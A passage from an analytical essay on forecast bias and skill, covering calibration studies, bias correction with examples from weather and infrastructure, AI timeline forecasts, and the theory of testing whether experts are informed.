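With p = 50%, q = 20% and r = 50%, this is about 55%. If the forecaster is perfectly patient, r is zero and the honest 50% is best.

To see whether people behave this way, Hoga and Lehmann used questions from Metaculus, which awards points soon after the answer is known. They sorted the questions by hand into two groups. In the first, with 775 questions, the answer came on a set date, as with an election. In the second, with 798, "yes" could come at any time but "no" only at the deadline. They compared each forecaster's calibration on the two kinds of question, using 202 people who had answered at least 40 of each, and weighted the forecasts so that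 both groups of questions covered similar topics. Comparing people with themselves matters because different people might choose different questions.

For events with fixed dates that happened 70% of the time, the forecasters' typical forecast was about 70%. For events of uncertain timing that happened equally often, it was 79%. The gap barely changed when Hoga and Lehmann kept only each person's first or last forecast on a question.

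They also estimated that miscalibration added 0.0023 to the Brier score for fixed dates and roughly 0.011 for uncertain timing. The square roots of these amounts give typical gaps of about 5 and 10 percentage points between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The difference between the two amounts is about 3.5% of 0.25, the Brier score for always answering 50%.

The calculation pools everybody's forecasts without the controls for topic or forecaster, so some of the difference may come from those. It also compares forecasts with outcomes separately at each percentage from 1% to 99%, and chance alone will produce some mismatch. If the forecasts at each percentage came from about 100 independent questions, perfectly calibrated forecasters would still score about 0.002, which is nearly all of the figure for fixed dates. Chance should add a similar amount to both figures, so the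 difference between them is more reliable than either figure.

Besides being impatient, people may overestimate how soon things will change. Hoga and Lehmann's best reply to this alternative explanation is another 197 questions that could resolve early only as "no", such as whether Germany would win the World Cup. Impatience should make those forecasts too low, and on average they were. But most of the questions were about competitions, so they are weak evidence about wars or technology. The median forecast in the main study also had a horizon of only 118 days. Hoga and Lehmann expect the effect to grow with the horizon, which would make forecasts of AI too early, but they have no data on horizons of decades.

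### Sound forecasts that look biased

A forecaster can fail these tests without making a mistake. One reason is that overestimates and underestimates may have different costs. If Ana is bidding for contracts and each month of overestimate costs her nine times as much as a month of underestimate, her best forecast is a date she has only a 10% chance of meeting. There would then be a 53% chance that all six projects overran, and her average error would not be evidence of poor judgement.

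*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) examined 108 professional forecasters of US output growth, 90 of whom forecast too little growth on average. Close to 30% failed a standard test at the 5% level. When the test allowed for forecasters treating errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other, only about 5% failed, which is what chance would produce. A modest difference in how they weighed the two kinds of error was enough to explain the change.

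That doesn't prove the forecasters were sound. Elliott and colleagues warn that their test probably has little power to detect mistakes in records this short. Allowing the losses from forecast errors to vary also makes almost any steady bias excusable, unless separate evidence shows what those losses were. Wang and Lee (2014), in *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, found that even the direction of the asymmetry in losses changed over time. A listener using such a forecast needs to know which losses the forecaster had in mind.

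Another reason is that the forecaster may have allowed for a rare event that didn't happen. Economists call this the *peso problem*, after the Mexican peso, which traders expected to lose value for years before the devaluation of 1976. Suppose an economy grows by 3% in a normal year but has a 5% chance each year of a crash, in which it shrinks by 7%. The right average forecast is

0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × (−7%) = 2.5%.

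There is a 36% chance of no crash in twenty years. The forecaster would then be half a point too low every year, which looks like a clear bias, but one crash would have brought the average error to zero. Similarly, someone who correctly gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in each of five decades would most likely have seen it arrive in none of them.

A long record of forecasts may contain very few separate outcomes. Someone who has made a thirty-year forecast every year since 1950 would have 47 forecasts that could be checked by 2026. But the forecasts made in 1950 and 1951 share 29 of their thirty years, so a surprise in one is nearly always a surprise in the other. Only about two and a half separate thirty-year periods fit into the 76 years. Treating the forecasts as 47 independent tests makes the standard error about four times too small, because it divides by the square root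 of 47 instead of the square root of 2.5. Statistical corrections for overlap exist, but they need many separate periods to work well.

### When most of the dates lie ahead

Forecasts of human-level AI have all these problems, and most of their errors aren't known yet. Averaging the known errors gives a result biased by censoring, because forecasts of early dates are the first to fail. Scoring events as they happen creates the opposite bias. If a forecaster gives each of ten inventions an even chance of arriving by 2050 and somebody scores only those that have arrived by 2026, every scored forecast will look too late. Hoga and Lehmann avoided this by leaving out questions whose deadlines hadn't passed, even if the answer was already known.

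The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression wouldn't work for forecasts of AI's arrival date, even after AI arrived. If it arrived in 2040, the outcome would be 2040 for every forecast. A line fitted to an outcome that never varies has a slope of zero, so even an excellent forecaster would seem to have given a fixed answer. Measuring the wait until AI instead of the year would give the outcome some variation, since the true wait shrinks by a year each year, but every forecast would still concern the same event. The regression needs forecasts of many different events, such as the smaller milestones in surveys of AI researchers.

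Forecast revisions can already be checked for bias. In the four surveys of machine-learning researchers since 2016, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 2, 12 and then 5 years earlier. This is only weak evidence that the researchers were slow to react, because different people answered each survey, and if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

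Counting directions can also mislead when the event could happen at any moment. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has the same chance of arriving each year, with a median wait of thirty years, and so gives it a 50% chance of arriving by a fixed date thirty years away. If a year passes without AI, that probability should fall by about 1.2 percentage points. If AI arrives that year, which has a 2.3% chance, it should rise by 50 points. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel, so the expected revision is zero, as Nordhaus's argument requires. Yet ten years without AI would produce ten small falls in a row, which would have a probability of only about one in a thousand if rises and falls were equally likely, as a count of directions assumes.

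Someone who repeated "thirty years" out of habit could produce the same ten revisions. No test on that record could tell the two forecasters apart, because they would differ only in their forecasts for other inventions, or in what they would have said if the evidence about AI had been different.

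## Correcting a new forecast for a known bias

Subtracting a known bias from a new forecast makes sense only if the old forecasts missed by a constant offset, the offset still exists, and the forecaster hasn't already allowed for it. The listener also has to estimate the offset from past errors, and an estimate based on only a few errors can be so inaccurate that the correction makes the forecast worse.

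### When subtracting the average error helps

Suppose a forecaster's errors average B years in the long run, with a standard deviation of σ. A listener knows n independent past errors and subtracts their average from the new forecast.

1. Without the correction, the expected squared error of the new forecast is B² + σ².
2. The average of n past errors is only an estimate of B. Its expected squared error is σ²/n.
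3. The correction removes the bias but brings in the error of the estimate, so the expected squared error becomes σ² + σ²/n.
4. The correction therefore helps only if B² is greater than σ²/n.

With a standard deviation of 15 years and four past cases, σ²/n is 225/4, or about 56, so the bias has to be more than 7.5 years. A bias of 10 years is worth removing and a bias of 5 is not. In this table, the typical error is the square root of the expected squared error:

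| True bias | Past cases | Typical error, uncorrected | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 | 18.0 years | 16.8 years |
| 5 years | 4 | 15.8 years | 16.8 years |
| 5 years | 9 | 15.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 5 years | 25 | 15.8 years | 15.3 years |

The gains are small even when the correction works, because the scatter remains.

In practice nobody knows the true bias, B. If four past errors average 10 years, some of that is probably luck. Luck is expected to add σ²/n, here 56, to the square of the observed average, so a fair estimate of B² is 100 − 56 = 44. This is less than 56, so it is too small to justify the correction. The observed average would have to be at least about 10.6 years.

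A compromise is to subtract only part of the average past error. With a true bias of 5 years and four past cases, subtracting 31% of that average gives a typical error of 15.6 years, slightly less than the error from leaving the forecast alone or correcting it fully. The listener can't calculate the best fraction exactly, because it depends on the unknown true bias, but a short record is a reason to make a smaller adjustment.

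Economists call this kind of adjustment an *intercept correction*. *postshock* (2026), a paper on software for forecasting after sudden shocks, cites 1996 work by Clements and Hendry showing that such corrections can reduce bias but make the errors more variable. The same trade-off exists in ecology. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) compares three practical ways of estimating a relationship from noisy data. With fewer than 50 observations, the uncorrected estimate had the smallest mean squared error.

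This rule assumes that the forecasts rise and fall with the actual outcomes. Adding six months to Ben's forecasts for building projects would make them right on average, but they still wouldn't distinguish a long project from a short one.

### Rerunning old weather

Weather services are unusually well placed to correct their forecasts because they can rerun them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces forecasts up to 46 days ahead. Over that time its model drifts, for example towards temperatures that are too low. ECMWF measures the drift by running *hindcasts*, which start today's model from the conditions on a past date, and comparing them with what happened next.

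*An Ensemble of Data-Driven Weather Prediction Models for Operational Sub-Seasonal Forecasting* (Weyn, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how ECMWF corrects a new forecast for a known bias. ECMWF runs hindcasts for the same time of year in each of the previous 20 years, averages their errors at each lead time, and uses the averages to correct the new forecast. The lead time matters because a forecast for next week has had less time to drift than one for next month.

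ECMWF's *Creation of SUBS-M-Climate* describes a system that currently uses 20 years, five start dates and 11 slightly different runs, giving 1,100 values for each location and lead time. These values aren't all independent, because the 11 runs predict the same weather. But even if only the 20 years counted as independent cases, a bias would be worth removing once it exceeded about 22% of the standard deviation, compared with 50% for four past cases.

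Weyn and colleagues compared ECMWF's temperature forecasts with those from their own machine-learning system. For forecasts four weeks ahead, their system scored about 4% better than ECMWF's raw forecasts. After bias correction, ECMWF's forecasts scored about 3% better. The correction helped less with forecasts of humidity and cloud cover, and sometimes made them worse.

ECMWF reruns its current model for past dates, so it doesn't have to assume that a new model has the same bias as an old one. It does have to start these hindcasts in the same way as the live forecasts. Vitart, Balsamo and colleagues report in *Use of ERA5 reanalysis to initialise re-forecasts proves beneficial* that when the two used inconsistent data on the state of the land surface, the mismatch produced false cold spells in summer forecasts for the Great Plains of North America.

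A human forecaster can't forget what they know and forecast again from an earlier date. An AI researcher in 2026, for example, already knows what happened after 2006. Correcting that researcher's forecast therefore means relying on errors made by other people, or by the same researcher when they knew less.

### The outside view

*Reference class forecasting* deliberately uses the errors in other people's forecasts to correct a new one. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that people planning a project concentrate on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. Kahneman later called concentrating on the project's details the *inside view* and considering how similar projects turned out the *outside view*.

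*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years. The expert had known about the other teams when he made his own guess, but hadn't used that knowledge until someone asked.

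The forecaster first chooses a class of similar past projects, then works out how their results were distributed, and then places the new project in that distribution. Kahneman and Tversky recommended moving the best guess towards the class average and also widening the range around it. Widening the range is easy to forget, but wide variation in the class's results is a reason to be less certain as well as less optimistic.

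Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, did more than anyone to bring the method into public works. In his data, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, after adjusting for inflation. Forecasts hadn't improved in seventy years. In 2003, the *Green Book*, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising projects, told officials to adjust explicitly for optimism using data from past projects. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to calculate the resulting additions to cost estimates, called *optimism-bias uplifts*, for transport projects.

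### The Edinburgh tram

The first practical use of this kind of correction was for Edinburgh's planned tram Line 2. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the line's promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers compared the line with 46 earlier rail projects and concluded that this total was too low. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives their new estimate as £400 million, which they thought left a 20% chance of an overrun.

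Part of that increase was a safety margin. Adding Flyvbjerg's average rail overrun of 44.7% to the base cost gives about £369 million. The remaining £31 million or so raises the chance of staying within the budget to 80%, so a central estimate should have been below £400 million.

Edinburgh never built the line in that estimate. It settled on a different one, from the airport to Newhaven, which had a budget of £545 million and was due to open in 2011, according to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*. The line opened in 2014 but ran only as far as York Place in the city centre. The council reported a cost of £776.7 million, but the public inquiry found that this left out some borrowing and other costs (The Edinburgh Reporter, 2023). The inquiry's best estimate was £835.7 million.

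That is 53% more than the £545 million budget, even though the project built less than planned. It is also more than twice the corrected estimate from 2004, but the later budget is a fairer comparison because the route and the prices had changed. One overrun also wouldn't refute an estimate that allowed a 20% chance of one.

The planners of that later budget had guidance on optimism and still produced a low figure. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, explain how this could happen. Government guidance suggested starting with an uplift of 66% for unusual civil-engineering projects, then reducing it for each risk that planners could show they were managing. Weak business cases accounted for 35% of the uplift. Planners who were optimistic about costs could be just as optimistic about how well they were managing these risks. If they judged their business case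 completely sound, they could cut the uplift from 66% to 43%, and similar judgements about design or technology would cut it further.

In 2005, the Edinburgh tram team said it was more than 95% sure of staying within its budget, although data it already had suggested a 20% risk of going over. By 2007, its risk analysis allowed only 15% for extra costs, supposedly enough to be 90% sure of staying within budget. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the eventual overrun at 52% after adjusting for inflation. In their data on 63 light-rail projects, 6% of the overruns were 143% or more, so Edinburgh's was well within the range that planners should have considered. They thought the team's approach was typical of its time. The inquiry was harsher and, according to The Herald, criticised the tram company for not following the guidance on optimism. Flyvbjerg helped create the official uplifts, so he wasn't a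 neutral judge of what happened when people underused them.

### Whether overruns show bias at all

Flyvbjerg argues that honest technical mistakes would produce overestimates about as often as underestimates, and that planners would make fewer of them as their data improved. Since neither has happened, he blames optimism and deliberate understatement by people who want their projects approved.

The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui have criticized Flyvbjerg for measuring overruns from an early budget, set before the design is settled. If a city later adds two stations, the extra cost looks like a forecasting error even though the forecast was for a smaller project. Overruns are much smaller when measured from the contract price. Flyvbjerg answers that people decided to build because of the early budget, so its accuracy matters most. Both baselines seem reasonable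 for different purposes. A builder who wants to know whether the contract price will hold shouldn't use uplifts calculated from early budgets.

Unbiased estimates can also lead to overruns if projects with lower estimates are more likely to be approved. Suppose every proposed project would really cost £100 million, and planners are equally likely to estimate £80 million, £100 million or £120 million, so their estimates are right on average. If the government builds only projects with estimates of £100 million or less, their average estimate is £90 million, and they overrun by 11% in total. An 11% uplift would be correct for the approved projects as a group but too high for the whole set of proposals.

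The cause of the bias also affects how long an uplift will work. If planners are optimistic, it may work for years. If they are understating costs to win approval, they can respond to a 50% uplift by submitting a lower base estimate, and past overruns would then be a poor guide to the next one.

### When the bias changes

The Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts show how quickly a correction can go wrong, because their bias changes direction depending on whether inflation is above or below the bank's target. Seong and Lee tested several corrections using only information available when the bank made each forecast. One subtracted the average of recent errors. Another subtracted a fraction of the latest error, since errors tended to persist for a while. The table shows the typical error after each correction as a multiple of the bank's own, so anything above 1 means the correction made things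 worse:

| Quarters ahead | Average error, 2016–19 | Latest error, 2016–19 | Average error, 2020–24 | Latest error, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.74 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

Subtracting the average error made the forecasts worse in seven of eight cases. Using the latest error helped in only three, although Seong and Lee describe that correction in their summary as consistently reducing the error.

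They also calculated separate averages for periods when inflation was above and below target. This should have dealt with the change of sign, and from 2016 to 2019 it improved the forecasts at three of the four horizons. After the pandemic began, it made them worse at all four, by 27% to 38%. Knowing the direction of the bias didn't help when its size changed and other shocks became much larger.

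*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes a similar effect in simulations where errors tended to persist at first and then became less predictable. Correcting for past errors cut the mean squared error by more than a quarter over the whole simulation. But once the errors became less predictable, the correction raised it by 11% to 21%, depending on how the size of the correction was chosen. Someone looking only at the overall result would have kept using the correction after it had started making the forecasts worse.

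Election polls give a simpler example. In 2012, the final averages of national US polls understated Barack Obama's lead by about three points. In 2016, they overstated Hillary Clinton's lead by about one point. Correcting the 2016 polls for the 2012 error would have added three points to Clinton's lead and increased the error from about one point to about four.

Polls overstated the Democratic lead in both 2020 and 2024, so using the 2020 error to correct the 2024 polls would have helped. But a forecaster in 2024 had little basis for choosing the 2020 error alone. The errors from 2012 to 2020 nearly cancelled out, so their average would have suggested almost no correction. Pollsters also change their methods after large errors. After 2016, for example, many began adjusting their samples for education, which removed one source of error and left others.

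With solar power, the direction of the error was much steadier but its size kept growing. For years, the International Energy Agency's main projections showed yearly installations of solar panels levelling off, while actual installations kept rising. (The agency describes these as scenarios that follow from particular policies, which makes them conditional forecasts at most.)

Suppose a forecaster always expects installations in five years to be the same as today, but they triple every five years, from 20 to 60, 180 and then 540 units. The first two forecasts are too low by 40 and 120, an average of 80. Adding 80 to the third forecast raises it from 180 to 260, still less than half the true figure of 540. Multiplying each forecast by three would give the right figure every time, because the forecaster's mistake is about the growth rate. But once growth slows, multiplying by three will produce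 large overestimates. Choosing the right form of correction therefore requires some understanding of why the forecasts were wrong, and with that understanding it may be easier to make a new forecast.

### Correcting twice

If a forecaster has already allowed for a bias, anyone who corrects for it again moves the forecast too far. The promoters' estimate of £320 million for the Edinburgh tram included a 25% allowance for contingency and optimism. The reviewers' estimate of £400 million was about 57% above the base cost of £255 million. Adding 57% to the £320 million would have given about £502 million and counted part of the allowance twice. To avoid this, a correction has to start from a figure that includes an allowance if the past forecasts did and excludes it if they didn't.

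Some statistical methods are designed to avoid double correction automatically. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tests one that estimates the recent bias and corrects for it only when the estimate is larger than ordinary noise would explain. When conditions suddenly changed and a model's forecasts kept missing in the same direction, the method improved the forecast ranges by up to 32% on a standard score. Models that quickly adjusted to their own errors had no lasting bias, so the method did not correct them. When conditions had not changed, it blocked more than 96% of the corrections.

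When forecasters adjust their own forecasts, the correction is harder to detect because they rarely say how large it is. Muehlhauser looked at this question for AI, where researchers grew more cautious after their early forecasts proved too optimistic. That caution weakens the argument, made by some people, that today's forecasts must be too optimistic because the early ones were. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, reportedly started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1977, he said it would take between five and 500 years. In 1984, senior researchers held a panel to warn their colleagues about inflated expectations, and introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse in support they feared.

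Modern researchers may have already allowed for the optimism of the 1960s in their forecasts, so a listener who adds twenty years to correct for it may be correcting twice. The researchers' own allowance may even be too large, because those embarrassed by their field's early dates have a reason to prefer late ones.

### Two opposite records for AI

The best-known early forecasts of human-level AI gave dates that were much too early, but more recent forecasts of AI test scores have mostly underestimated progress. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system then scored about 7%. Forecasters expected a score of about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% in 2025. A Google model reached 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than they expected.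 Forecasters also underestimated progress on two of the other benchmarks, but they overestimated it on the fourth, which tested whether image-recognition systems could resist deliberate tampering.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed a 2022 tournament and found larger errors. The median AI expert had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, about five and ten years earlier than forecast. In 2026, the institute judged that experts were still underestimating benchmark scores.

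Suppose someone in 2026 gives 2040 as the median date for human-level AI. A listener who thinks of the early optimists might add twenty years and get 2060, while one who thinks of the recent contests might subtract five and get 2035. Both are correcting for a real pattern of errors, and their answers differ by 25 years only because they chose different reference classes.

Flyvbjerg advises choosing a reference class broad enough for useful statistics but narrow enough for its members to be comparable. These aims conflict for AI forecasts. The early forecasts covered the right event over a span of decades, but the forecasters had never seen a system like today's. The recent contests involved modern forecasters and AI, but covered test results a few years ahead. An AI can pass a difficult exam long before it can do the work of the people who set it. So a forecaster could underestimate how fast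 scores will rise and overestimate how quickly high scores will lead to human-level AI, and the two errors could cancel out, leaving a date that needs no correction.

Neither class has many independent cases. The early dates were all about one event, and many of the misses in the benchmark contests happened because language models improved faster than people expected. If each class amounts to about one independent case, n in the rule is close to 1, and a correction helps only if the bias is larger than the standard deviation of the errors. With a standard deviation of 15 years, subtracting five years wouldn't help. A bias of twenty years would be large enough, but only if it had lasted from the 1960s to today.

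Cotra's forecast suggests that the past bias toward optimism hadn't continued. If her date was about twenty years too late, as Astral Codex Ten judged, anyone who added twenty years to it in 2020 to correct for that bias would have doubled the error.

A listener can reasonably apply the recent record to questions like those it covers. If an expert expects AI to reach some exam score in 2030, moving the date somewhat earlier seems sensible, at least while experts keep making the same mistake. For the date of human-level AI, no one has shown that either record gives the right adjustment, and someone choosing between them can move the forecast in whichever direction they already preferred. Kahneman and Tversky's advice to widen the range is easier to follow here, because it works without knowing the direction of the next error. If the forecaster who said 2040 was 80% sure that human-level AI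 would arrive between 2035 and 2045, both records would give a listener reason to doubt that range, even if the listener kept the median at 2040.

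## Telling skill from luck

When human-level AI arrives, somebody will probably have predicted the year. That person may have understood AI better than everyone else, or may just have been lucky. A correct prediction won't show which, because so many people have predicted so many different dates.

Suppose 95 people, the number of dated forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, each pick a year at random from the next 75, and AI arrives in year 30. There is a 72% chance that at least one names exactly that year, and on average about six score a hit, meaning they come within two years of it. Now suppose a tenth of the 95 have some skill, which gives each of them a 20% chance of a hit, compared with 6.7% for each guesser. On average the skilled people get about two hits and the guessers get nearly six, so a hit raises the chance that someone is skilled from one in ten to one in four, which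 makes it some evidence of skill. A second independent hit would raise the chance to 50% and a third to 75%, but those forecasts would have to be about other events, because AI arrives only once.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of a series of events, and 70% of them happen. Her average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is 0.04 worse.

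Luck can easily hide a lead that small. When an event happens, she gains 0.16 on the person who says 50%, and when it doesn't, she loses 0.24. The standard deviation of her lead on a single question is therefore 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.18. Over n independent questions, the standard error of her average lead is 0.18/√n. For a lead of 0.04 to equal two standard errors,

n = (2 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 84.

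Even with 84 questions, she has only about an even chance of showing a lead that large, because her luck will be worse than average about half the time. She would need roughly 170 questions to have an 80% chance. After ten questions, she has a 15% chance of being behind the person who always says 50% and a 20% chance of being tied with them. Someone who gives 70% to ten coin tosses has a 17% chance of being ahead of that same person.

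The number depends heavily on how confident the forecaster can afford to be:

| Stated probability, if correct | Average lead over "always 50%" | Standard deviation per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 384 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.18 | 84 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 29 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 9 |

Always saying 50% is also an easy standard to beat. It would take about 336 questions to tell the 70% forecaster apart from a rival who says 60% about the same events.

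Hardly anyone makes that many date forecasts, and most people who forecast human-level AI give just one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made unusually many. On 1 January 2018, he published about 40 predictions on driverless cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050. In his first yearly review, Brooks (2019) could settle only five. All five were right, but one was that academics would start complaining about the limits of deep learning, and he had noted when he made it that they already were. In two others, he predicted only that something wouldn't happen before a certain year. His predictions also overlap, so if driverless taxis had spread much faster than he expected, many of his dates would have been wrong together.

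### People who call the big surprise

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that correctly predicting something nobody else expected can be a sign of poor judgement, even though it makes a forecaster look especially skilled. According to the summary in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, their explanation is that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls.

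Suppose, for example, that yearly changes in a price average zero, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Forecasters get a hint of each change, but the hint contains an error that is typically just as large. The changes and the errors both follow a bell curve. The best forecast is half the hint, because on average the other half is noise. An overreactor who forecasts the whole hint has an average squared error of 1, twice that of someone who forecasts half.

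Then one year the price jumps by three points. The overreactor has a 68% chance of having forecast the jump to within a point, compared with 16% for the careful forecaster. If the two types are equally common, a person who forecast the jump that closely is an overreactor about 81% of the time. The overreactor also forecasts rises of two points or more in about 8% of years, although such rises happen in only about 2%, but people are less likely to remember the false alarms.

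To test the idea, Denrell and Fang ran two laboratory experiments and examined professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those whose contrarian predictions had come true once or twice gained a reputation for insight, even though they were wrong more often than not.

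The *Journal* data covered only three years of quarterly forecasts, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. A writer at Daily Speculations, a financial blog, complained that this period was short and already old, and wondered why Denrell and Fang hadn't used more data. That seems a fair worry, because everyone was forecasting the same economy over about a dozen quarters. The contrarians might have ranked higher if the data had included a financial crisis. But the explanation doesn't depend on those three years, and it suggests that when someone has correctly predicted a surprising event, their other forecasts matter more than the famous one, particularly any dramatic predictions that failed.

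### Whether the best forecasters stay the best

If success were only luck, the people who did best one year would do no better than average the next. The largest tests of this come from tournaments that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began running in 2011. Forecasters answered questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers.

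*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of the project's volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years. Volunteers could choose their questions, so the researchers measured each score relative to other people's scores on the same question. After the first 25 questions closed, they picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had each answered about 15 questions. On the remaining questions, the two groups' scores stayed 0.54 standard deviations apart on average. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people did well or badly across questions, was 0.88. It would be near zero if scores were all luck and 1 if they were perfectly consistent.

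This result is consistent with the calculation that 84 questions are needed to show that a particular person is skilled. Fifteen questions are too few for that, but with 100 people in each group, most of their individual luck averages out. The result therefore shows that some people are skilled, but leaves a lot of doubt about which ones.

Some of the consistency also came from working conditions. The project had randomly assigned people to work in teams or alone, and had trained some of them in probability. Both teamwork and training improved accuracy, and people stayed in the same condition in the second year if the project continued it. A forecaster could therefore score well in both years partly because of a good team.

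The same problem affects the evidence on *superforecasters*, the top 2% each year, whom the project moved into elite teams. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the scores of five teams of 12 superforecasters didn't fall back toward the mean the following year, as they would have if luck had put them on top. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives less striking figures from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the year-to-year correlation in performance was 0.65 across all forecasters.

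By luck alone, only about 2% would have stayed in the top 2%, so 70% is impressive. It is also much higher than the roughly one-quarter expected from a correlation of 0.65 if scores follow a bell curve. The elite teams probably account for some of the difference, and being called a superforecaster may also have contributed by making people try harder. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't separated these effects and planned experiments to do so.

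Mellers and colleagues' questions stayed open for an average of 109 days, so the tournaments are evidence of skill at forecasting a few months ahead. People who forecast events decades away have far less chance to practise and learn from their mistakes.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

The tournaments scored people on accuracy, which is much harder to fake than calibration alone. Suppose a forecaster has given 30 events a 70% chance each, and only 15 have happened. He can make his record look calibrated by also giving 70% to 20 events that are certain to happen. Then 35 of his 50 events will have happened, which is 70%.

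That trick requires him to know about some events that are certain. But in 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a proof that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the events. Hart (2022) recounts in *Calibrated Forecasts* that they wrote it up in 1991, and several journals rejected it on the grounds that the result couldn't be true.

The result is impossible for a forecaster with a fixed rule. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes the classic counterexample, in which a rainmaker who knows the rule makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

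A forecaster can escape this, using only a record of his own errors, by choosing at random between two nearby numbers. Suppose it has rained on six more of his 40% days than it should have, and on three fewer of his 50% days. Today he says 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. If it rains, the 40% forecast would make his first error worse, but the more likely 50% forecast would reduce his second. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. With these odds, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whatever the weather does. The rainmaker may know the odds, but has to choose the weather without knowing which number will come up. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) builds general methods on this kind of hedging.

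Hart's proof doesn't construct a method, but it makes clearer why one must exist:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's plan, including any random choices in it. He could then announce the true chance of rain each day, rounded to one of a fixed set of numbers, and he would be well calibrated in the long run.
2. So for every plan the rainmaker might have, the forecaster has a good reply.
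3. The *minimax theorem* says that in a game with finitely many moves, a player who has a good reply to every plan also has a single random plan that does equally well on average against all of them.
4. The forecaster can therefore use that random plan without knowing what the rainmaker will do.

Rock-paper-scissors is a familiar example of the third step, which is the surprising one. If you knew how often your opponent would play each move, you could choose a reply that at least broke even. But even if you know nothing about your opponent, you can break even on average by playing each move a third of the time.

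Hart also calculates that after N³ forecasts, the average gap between the forecaster's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies should be at most 1/N. Reducing the gap to ten percentage points takes 1,000 forecasts, and reducing it to one point takes a million.

### Why harder tests have the same problem

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that using a stricter test than calibration often doesn't help, and he, Wojciech Olszewski and others later extended the result. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes the problem using a tester, Alice, and a supposed expert, Bob. Before any data come in, Bob announces a theory that gives a probability for every possible sequence of outcomes. Alice wants a test that will almost always pass him if the theory is true.

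That reasonable requirement lets an ignorant Bob pass the test. For any random process that might generate the data, Bob has a theory that would probably pass, which is the true description of that process. The minimax reasoning then shows that he can choose a theory at random in a way that will probably pass whatever happens. This works for any test that uses only the forecasts a theory made along the way and the actual outcomes, as most standard tests do.

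Penalizing Bob for failure doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Alice offers a reward worth 1 for announcing a theory and imposes a penalty worth 10 if her test rejects it. An ignorant Bob with a 99% chance of passing expects to gain 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.9, so he accepts, as a real expert would. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the pass-or-fail test with contracts that pay the expert according to the outcomes. If experts can keep acquiring information, some of these contracts can attract informed experts and deter charlatans.

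Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that Bob can't be sure of passing. It examines his whole theory, including what he would have forecast had events gone differently. However he randomises, he is certain to fail on some sequences of outcomes, but Alice may be unlikely to see one of them. Given any finite list of processes, however long, Bob can choose his theory so that he will almost certainly pass if the data come from any process on the list.

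### Comparing experts and limiting their theories

Alice has a better chance if she can test Bob against someone who is informed. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) found that comparing two experts reverses the impossibility result when one of them is informed.

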